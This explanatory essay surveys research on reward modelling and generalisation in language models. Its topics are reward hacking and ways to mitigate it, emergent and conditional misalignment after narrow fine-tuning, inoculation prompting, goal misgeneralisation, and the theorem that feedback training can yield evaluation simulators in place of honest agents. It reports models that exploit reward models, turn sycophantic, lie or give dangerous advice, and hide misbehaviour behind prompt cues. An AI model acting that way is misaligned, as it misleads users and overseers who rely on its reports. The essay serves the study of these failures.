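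Suppose an ensemble consists of the three rewards in the table. Their average is (1, 1), which still rewards padding. Taking the lowest of the three scores instead gives an inaccurate answer 0, however long it is. This works only if the members differ. If they all have the same penalty on squared weights, they all learn (1, 1) and give padding a score of 10, and the lack of disagreement can be mistaken for certainty.

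### Pricing the uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues show that the usual ways of combining an ensemble are versions of one formula. If p is the distribution of scores that an answer might deserve, a cautious learner should use

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

with the average taken over p. They use the same β as in the policy's objective, though they note that the two could differ. As β grows, the result approaches the average score, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest. For the padded answer, which the three rewards score at 0, 10 and 20, it is 4.8 when β is 5 and 1.1 when β is 1.

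For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortcut for small ensembles, but with β at 1 it gives the padded answer −40, far below the score any member would give it. A variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the result is only as good as the distribution p.

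*RewardUQ* (2026) tests those distributions by comparing several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward models under common conditions. It leaves out policy training to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it can't show whether better estimates prevent a policy from exploiting the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains policies, and lowers rewards both where value estimates disagree and where annotators disagree. With 10% to 30% noise in the annotations, the method kept safety violations near zero, while the baselines' violations rose almost in proportion to the noise. This result is encouraging, but neither kind of disagreement would reveal a shortcut that every estimate and every annotator shares.

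### Removing a shortcut

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to change what the reward model learns. They build the score from non-negative hidden factors, with a prior that favours few factors overall and only a few active for any one answer. They report less exploitation of the reward and better results on unfamiliar data. But favouring sparse rewards can't separate length from accuracy in the worked example if both predict the choices equally well, because a reward based only on length is just as sparse as one based only on accuracy.

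A more direct approach is to specify which feature the learner should ignore. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the causes of a preference from other features of the answer. On mathematical problems, its model's average reward hardly varied with answer length (standard deviation 0.03). The ordinary reward models gave long answers markedly lower rewards on these problems, the reverse of the usual bias, so a fixed penalty on length would have made them worse.

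Correcting for one feature can also shift weight to others. Suppose the preferred answers are also one unit more agreeable to the user. With three features and the penalty on squared weights, each feature gets a weight of 0.67. If the designer forces the weight on length to zero, the weights on accuracy and agreeableness rise to 1 each. The model predicts the same choices, but it now rewards agreeableness 50% more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this effect in language models and identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length.

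Length is sometimes relevant. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to rate thorough explanations more highly, and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two standard corrections for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

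New evidence avoids some of these difficulties. If two answers differ in length but tie in quality, the learner can infer that length doesn't matter in that case, though it may in others. Earlier methods trained on large numbers of such ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, and trains on those with the largest estimated effect. Someone still has to suspect that length is a spurious feature and judge whether the answers tie.

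### When nobody supplies a loser

Often the only data are good answers that people have written. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of these answers, which is behaviour cloning. To learn a reward as well, the learner needs other answers to compare them with, and the easiest ones to get are the model's own.

Inverse reinforcement learning for language models alternates between two steps. The first trains the reward model to score human answers higher and answers sampled from the current policy lower. The second trains the policy on the new reward. This is again the maximum entropy update, but with samples from the policy replacing the sum over all possible texts, which is too large to compute.

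Self-play fine-tuning (2024) does the same without a separate reward model. For each prompt, it treats the human answer as the winner and an answer from the previous version of the model as the loser. It then trains on these pairs much as direct preference optimisation would, and repeats the process with the improved model.

Suppose that people answer a prompt with X 70% of the time and Y 30%, while the model answers X 40%, Y 30% and Z 30%. People's answers are treated as winners and the model's as losers. X wins more often than it loses, so its score rises. Z only loses, so its score falls. Y wins and loses equally often, so its score stays the same on average. Once the model gives each answer as often as people do, every score stays the same on average and training stops.

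The learner treats the model's answers as negative examples only because a person didn't write them, even though nobody has judged them to be worse. If people make typing errors and the model doesn't, the learned reward will favor typing errors. If the model begins to answer better than the people it learns from, training will pull it back towards their level.

This method improves on a fixed set of comparisons because the losing examples change with the policy. If the reaching robot began to spin, spinning would appear among the losing examples in the next round, and its reward would fall. The method therefore collects evidence about the behavior the policy is currently using to exploit the reward, but it can only teach the policy to resemble the demonstrations.

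### Only good outputs, or only bad ones

Feedback may also arrive without pairs, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, give a single objective for such data. The policy maximises

α × (average log π of good outputs) − (1 − α) × (average log π of bad outputs) − β × KL(π_ref, π).

With α = 1 it learns only from good outputs, and with α = 0 only from bad ones.

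Learning from good outputs is stable by itself. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers the rest, and the objective has an upper bound. Learning from bad outputs has no such bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so making a bad output rarer always improves the objective. The objective also doesn't specify where the lost probability should go. In an ordinary network, lowering the probability of a bad output tends to raise the others in proportion to how likely they already are. The most likely output gains the most, and the policy can collapse onto it even if it isn't the best.

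The KL term prevents this by keeping the policy close to the old one. Suppose the old policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and people have rejected C and said nothing about A and B.

| Strength of the anchor, β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | no stable best policy | | |
| 5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The anchor's pull on C balances the push from the rejections when β equals 1 divided by the share of bad outputs, which gives β = 1/0.2 = 5 here. The resulting policy never produces C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, as it would if trained on A and B as good answers. With a weaker anchor, the push against C has no limit. With a stronger one, the policy still produces C some of the time.

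Learning from bad outputs still requires positive evidence, which comes from the old policy. An output that nobody rejected counts as acceptable to the extent that the old policy already produced it. Self-play makes the opposite assumption and treats the old policy's outputs as the bad examples.

In simulated control tasks, Abdolmaleki and colleagues sampled four actions at a time and labelled the better two good and the others bad. Half the actions were bad, so the balancing value of β is 2, which they also used for learning from bad actions alone. β had to be above 1 for the policy to learn well from bad actions, but it hardly mattered when the policy learned from good actions alone.

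They also tested a robot that stacks blocks, using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. They used a value estimate to label the moves in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Copy all the recordings | 24 |
| Learn from good moves only | 27 |
| Copy everything and learn from good moves | 26 |
| Copy everything and learn from bad moves | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

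Here the robot learned far more from the bad moves than from the good ones. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The robot already had plenty of behaviour to copy, and mainly had to learn which parts to leave out.

Gemma 2B, a small language model, learned faster from good and bad answers together than from either alone. With both, it was also quickest to exploit the reward model that supplied the labels. Partway through training, the reward model's scores were high, but GPT-4, used as an independent judge, had begun to rate the answers lower.

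### Do rejections teach more reliably?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, March 2026) argues that prohibitions are a better training signal than preferences. According to Cheng, a preference depends on accuracy, tone, length and context together, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it, and models learn surface features such as agreement with the user. Cheng argues that prohibitions, by contrast, are separate, finite in number and easy to check, and that each new one rules out more answers until almost any that remain are acceptable. The paper reports no new experiments, but it cites several methods that work well with rejections alone, including one that matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematical problems by penalising only wrong solutions.

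Cheng bases the asymmetry on Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a universal claim while no number of confirmations proves it. But what counts as a counterexample depends on the claim. An accepted answer refutes "nothing is allowed" just as a rejected answer refutes "everything is allowed". Gold's theorem also applies in reverse, so if the sets in his proof contain the forbidden numbers, no learner can identify every set from rejections alone. Neither kind of label is better in general, because the result depends on which hypotheses the learner has to distinguish.

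Eliminating wrong answers also doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. Ruling out 17, 18 and 19 as the solution to an equation leaves infinitely many wrong numbers, while one correct example gives the solution. Cheng argues that penalties work because pretraining already makes the model favour plausible answers. That seems right, but this reliance on pretraining limits the method. Suppose the correct solution has a probability of one in a million. If penalties remove wrong answers that made up 99% of the old policy's output, and the rest keep their proportions, the correct one still appears only once in 10,000 tries.

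Rejections don't prevent the learner from picking up spurious features either. A rejected answer doesn't identify what was wrong with it, as a written rule such as "don't invent citations" would. If the rejected answers are all short as well as inaccurate, the learner can learn to penalize short answers, just as it could from pairs. The same people also supply both the rejections and the comparisons, and someone who prefers flattery is unlikely to report it as a fault.

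Some of the cited evidence doesn't isolate the effect of rejected answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation learns from answers labelled desirable as well as undesirable ones. Constitutional AI starts from written principles, but it also trains a preference model on comparisons that an AI makes. The experiments by Abdolmaleki and colleagues are a closer test, with mixed results. Bad examples were more useful than good ones in the stacking task, but using both worked best there and led to the fastest learning with the language model. Good examples were more reliable in one ordinary sense, because learning from bad ones failed unless the researchers chose the strength of the anchor carefully.

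Cheng would use rejections for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and keep preferences for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone. That division is plausible where people can write down a prohibition and check whether an answer breaks it. It is harder to apply to cases such as private information, where the same answer can be right or wrong depending on who is asking.

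## Language models that generalise from narrow examples

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 208 short examples. In each one, the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. After three passes through the examples, the model behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century even in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was right only from 1876 to 1889.

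A model that learned to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, which learned to name only Israeli dishes, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues reproduced selected results on open models, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4.1. But they chose a few striking cases, so their results don't show how often narrow training has such broad effects.

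### The narrow hypothesis fits just as well

The bird examples leave at least three hypotheses about the assistant:

- **Modern:** it answers every question as a present-day assistant would.
- **Birds only:** it answers questions about birds in a nineteenth-century manner and everything else in a modern one.
- **Nineteenth century:** it answers everything in a nineteenth-century manner.

Under these three hypotheses, the assistant uses the old manner for no questions, only questions about birds, or all questions, so each set of questions contains the one before it. The data quickly rule out the first, modern hypothesis. Even if a modern assistant gave an archaic name one time in ten, the 208 answers would be 10²⁰⁸ times as likely under the hypothesis that the assistant always gives one.

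But the two remaining hypotheses make identical predictions about birds, so neither the 208 examples nor any number of additional bird names can change their prior odds. Berwick's subset principle would select "birds only". GPT-4.1 ended up with the broadest of the three hypotheses. A few modern answers to questions about other topics could have corrected it, but the training data contained none.

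The size principle doesn't help, because the researchers chose the questions rather than drawing them at random from those that should get an old-fashioned answer. This kind of fine-tuning also only trains the model to produce the answers, given the questions.

### Where the preference for breadth comes from

Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning penalises the birds-only hypothesis for being more complex. Their evidence comes from a related 2025 study, in which Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. Narrow misbehaviour required a larger parameter norm (a measure of the overall size of the numbers that training adjusts) than general misbehaviour that fit the training data equally well. The same test would work on the bird models.

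This doesn't explain why the narrow version should be more complex, since "only when asked about birds" is a short phrase in English. Betley and colleagues suggest that the reason is pretraining. GPT-4.1's training data includes many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, but presumably none by someone who sounds Victorian only when discussing birds. The model should therefore already represent the era well before fine-tuning. A short round of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, probably uses that existing representation. As with the burrito rules, what counts as simple depends on the concepts the learner already has.

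They call this speculation, but the experiment with Israeli dishes offers some support. They examined the model's internal features (patterns of activity associated with particular concepts) and found that features related to Israel in general increased, but those related to Israeli food did not.

The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, is a more ambitious version of the idea. According to this theory, pretraining teaches a language model a range of characters, and later training changes how likely the assistant is to be each of them. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested how well this and other ideas predict side effects. They tried to raise each of 24 traits in three models, using system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuning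 or reinforcement learning, and measured how much the other traits changed. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait.

The side effects of fine-tuning a model correlated at 0.71 with those of fine-tuning other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this challenges the strong form of the persona account, in which training only selects a character and the method should matter little. Correlations between traits in humans predicted the side effects of fine-tuning less well (0.32), as did forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model (about 0.35 at best). One unwelcome side effect was that models trained to be cooperative became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

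Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, so individual effects may not be reliable. But the high correlation between models suggests that they share much of their inductive bias, though nobody can yet describe that bias well enough to predict the effect of a new dataset.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

Broad generalisation was already a safety concern before the bird experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by an overlapping team, who trained a model to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without warning them. The model also began to misbehave in other contexts, lying about facts, giving dangerous medical advice and praising Nazis. The team called this *emergent misalignment*.

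The most informative control also used insecure code, but the user asked for it for educational purposes. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment in the original study. The assistant's output was insecure in both cases, so the broad change can't come from the code alone.

The difference makes sense if the examples are evidence about what kind of assistant would produce them. Suppose a malicious assistant slips a flaw into half of its programs and a well-meaning one does so by accident in 1% of them. Each unrequested flaw then favours malice by 50 to 1. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant might comply 90% of the time, and the same program favours neither. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

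Examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This model also became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the odd answers still count as signs of ill intent. This inference is less obvious than the one from insecure code, and it shows how hard it would be to find every risky dataset by looking for harmful content.

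### Changing what the examples are evidence of

The educational control suggests a remedy. If a request can explain away bad behaviour, developers can add one to the training data. Tan and colleagues begin each training example with a short system prompt requesting the trait they *don't* want the model to acquire, and remove the prompt when they use the model. They call this *inoculation prompting*.

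In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capital letters in ordinary conversation. Every training answer had both traits, so the data provided no basis for learning one without the other. They then trained new models on the same questions and answers with different prompts.

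| Prompt during training | Spanish in later conversation | Capitals in later conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The separation wasn't perfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals. This didn't happen with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but when only the Spanish half carried an inoculation prompt, it reliably answered in French.

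Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. As in training a reward model, the push towards an observed answer depends on 1 − P, where P is the answer's current probability. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 99% of the time when told to, the instruction reduces 1 − P from 0.99 to 0.01. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

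Several of their results support this. With insecure code, a prompt mentioning that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the broad misalignment, but a similar prompt without that information did not. They also taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

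The explanation also implies that a prompt should work better the more strongly it brings out the trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wichers and colleagues that found this correlation. But it also reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it before training, possibly because the model refused. A model with good safety training may therefore be harder to inoculate.

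Betley and colleagues expect inoculation to help with their datasets, but point out that it also requires knowing in advance which unwanted generalisation to name. For example, few people preparing a list of bird names would think to tell the model that it lives in the nineteenth century.

### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

Inoculation may work for a less reassuring reason. If every training example begins with the same prompt, the rules "behave this way" and "behave this way after a prompt like this one" fit the data equally well. The model may have learned the unwanted behaviour in full and tied it to the prompt. Removing the prompt would then hide the behaviour without showing that it is gone.

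Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still brought out misalignment in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. On three datasets, they found that inoculation removed the misalignment on standard test questions, but it returned when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. Even an innocent prompt, or one with the opposite meaning, could bring it back if its form was similar. They also retested the educational control. GPT-4.1 trained on that data was significantly misaligned when the questions contained cues from the training prompts, so stating an educational purpose had prevented less misalignment than it first appeared.

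The same thing happened when the researchers diluted the bad data. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the coding examples. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't eliminate the effect either.

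Ordinary conversations provide examples of normal behaviour outside the narrow context, which the bird data lacked. They rule out the hypothesis that the assistant misbehaves everywhere, but not the hypothesis that it misbehaves in contexts that resemble the bad examples, and the model seems to learn the second one instead. Standard tests resemble the ordinary conversations, so they miss the problem.

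Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked which prompts bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice, using an inoculation prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. An instruction to be malicious can also affect a model that has not been fine-tuned, so obedience may explain part of that increase, and the results with milder prompts are more informative.

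For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, the similarity between these states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24, so similar wording didn't predict the behaviour. The experiments don't establish that the internal state causes the behaviour, but comparing internal states may help testers find prompts they wouldn't otherwise think of.

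A related method, which uses a specially learned word in the inoculation prompts, did no better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, on questions unlike those in training, its model had a misalignment score of 0.17 without any cue and between 0.27 and 0.37 with three different cues.

Defenders of inoculation can reply that it still helps, and Dubiński and colleagues agree that it often eliminates misalignment in ordinary use and reduces it even when cues are present. They also found less conditional misalignment when the model learned from answers it had generated itself or from answers that included reasoning. Both methods are closer to how developers train large models, but neither removed the problem.

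In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues accept much of the criticism and attribute the problem to missing evidence. When every example has the same prompt, the model has no evidence that the wanted trait belongs in other contexts too, or that the unwanted one doesn't. They found that the wanted trait also weakens once the prompt is removed. Reduced surprise alone can't easily explain this, because the prompt never mentioned that trait. The result suggests that training partly ties everything the model learns to the prompt.

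Their remedy is to find some safe examples, which show only the wanted trait, and pair them with varied prompts, including negated versions of the inoculation prompt. In their main test, safe examples made up 5% of the original data, and the researchers repeated these until they filled a quarter of the training set. On average across five pairs of traits, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait no more often than models trained only on safe data when prompts were unrelated to the inoculation prompt or merely resembled it. Using a single neutral prompt for the safe examples helped less than using a varied set.

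When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately sorted contaminated examples in with the safe ones, the unwanted trait returned. Sorting safe examples in with the contaminated ones did little harm, so they recommend inoculating whenever there is doubt. The original prompt still brings out the unwanted trait, by design, but pairing it with some safe answers can weaken that link.

### Two goals that coincide

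In reinforcement learning, low rewards can correct an agent's mistaken goal, but only in situations where that goal leads to different behaviour from the intended one. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. It still played competently, but towards the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*.

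Putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels prevented this. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller percentages. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined what happens when such levels are rarer. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can miss a substantial amount of the intended reward.

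Suppose that the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can lose at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. If every level is distinguishing after deployment, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average loss rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.8.

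One level that distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one is enough in principle to refute the wrong goal, but an agent can still learn it if such levels are rare, because training maximises an average over levels and never quite reaches the maximum. The theorem shows only that an agent could learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns also depends on its inductive bias.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The last column shows roughly what share of levels had to be distinguishing ones before ordinary training, on randomly drawn levels, began to produce the intended behaviour.

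| Intended goal | Goal that usually coincides | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish under the cheese | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Training for longer helped only slightly in the maze with the dish, where they tried it.

One proposal is to let an adversary pick the training levels with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. Some policy does as well as possible in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most 0.01 falls short of the best policy by at most 0.01 on average, whatever mixture of levels it meets later.

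That guarantee holds only for an ideal adversary. Real adversaries did better than ordinary training in most of the tests. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all versions tested were reliable when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, succeeded in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But an adversary usually has to estimate regret from the best score achieved so far. In the maze with chests, high scores were rare in distinguishing levels, so its estimates of the best possible score there were too low, and the editing adversary did worse than random selection. If the training set contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

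The method also assumes that the designer can give the correct reward in any level the adversary picks. That is easy when the goal is cheese in a maze, but not for questions the designer can't answer.

### Labels that are always correct

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code contains bugs, using labels from a human engineer and only code that the engineer can judge without error. The model could then get every training label right either by reporting whether the code is correct, to the best of its knowledge, or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. These two policies differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the developers most need the model's help.

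The example comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026). They call an agent *honest* if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. They prove two results about training on an evaluator's feedback.

The easier problem is that evaluators make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn the pattern in these mistakes, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, which predicts the evaluator's labels instead of reporting the truth. Suppose that evaluators mislabel 50 of 10,000 programs in a predictable way. An agent that reports the truth matches 99.5% of the labels, while a simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still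 do best by being honest.

Without the 50 programs, the two policies tie. By the main theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. More correct labels of the same kind don't help, because both policies predict all of them. Even if an adversary found a program that distinguished the policies, there would be nobody to label it correctly.

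The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, so it can't directly reward a match with a hidden fact or with the agent's private beliefs.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training data, and may produce any of them.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables.
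- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call the assumption about the evaluator overly optimistic.

The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answer doesn't affect the world it describes, and that the best policy changes when the world does.

The assumption most open to doubt is that training does not favour one hypothesis over another that fits equally well. The bird experiment shows that it can do so strongly. If training favours honest agents in the same way, the developers may get one, although they could not be sure of it from the labels. Simplicity could favour either the honest agent or the simulator. Representing the engineer's judgement as well as the code seems more complex than just reporting on the code. But a language model has learned from a great deal of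 human judgement, and may represent that more readily than the truth about a subtle bug.

The theorem also covers only methods that depend on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might base some of the feedback on a model's internal workings, where an honest agent and a simulator could differ even when they give the same answers. That would require a way to recognise what the model believes, which they do not offer.
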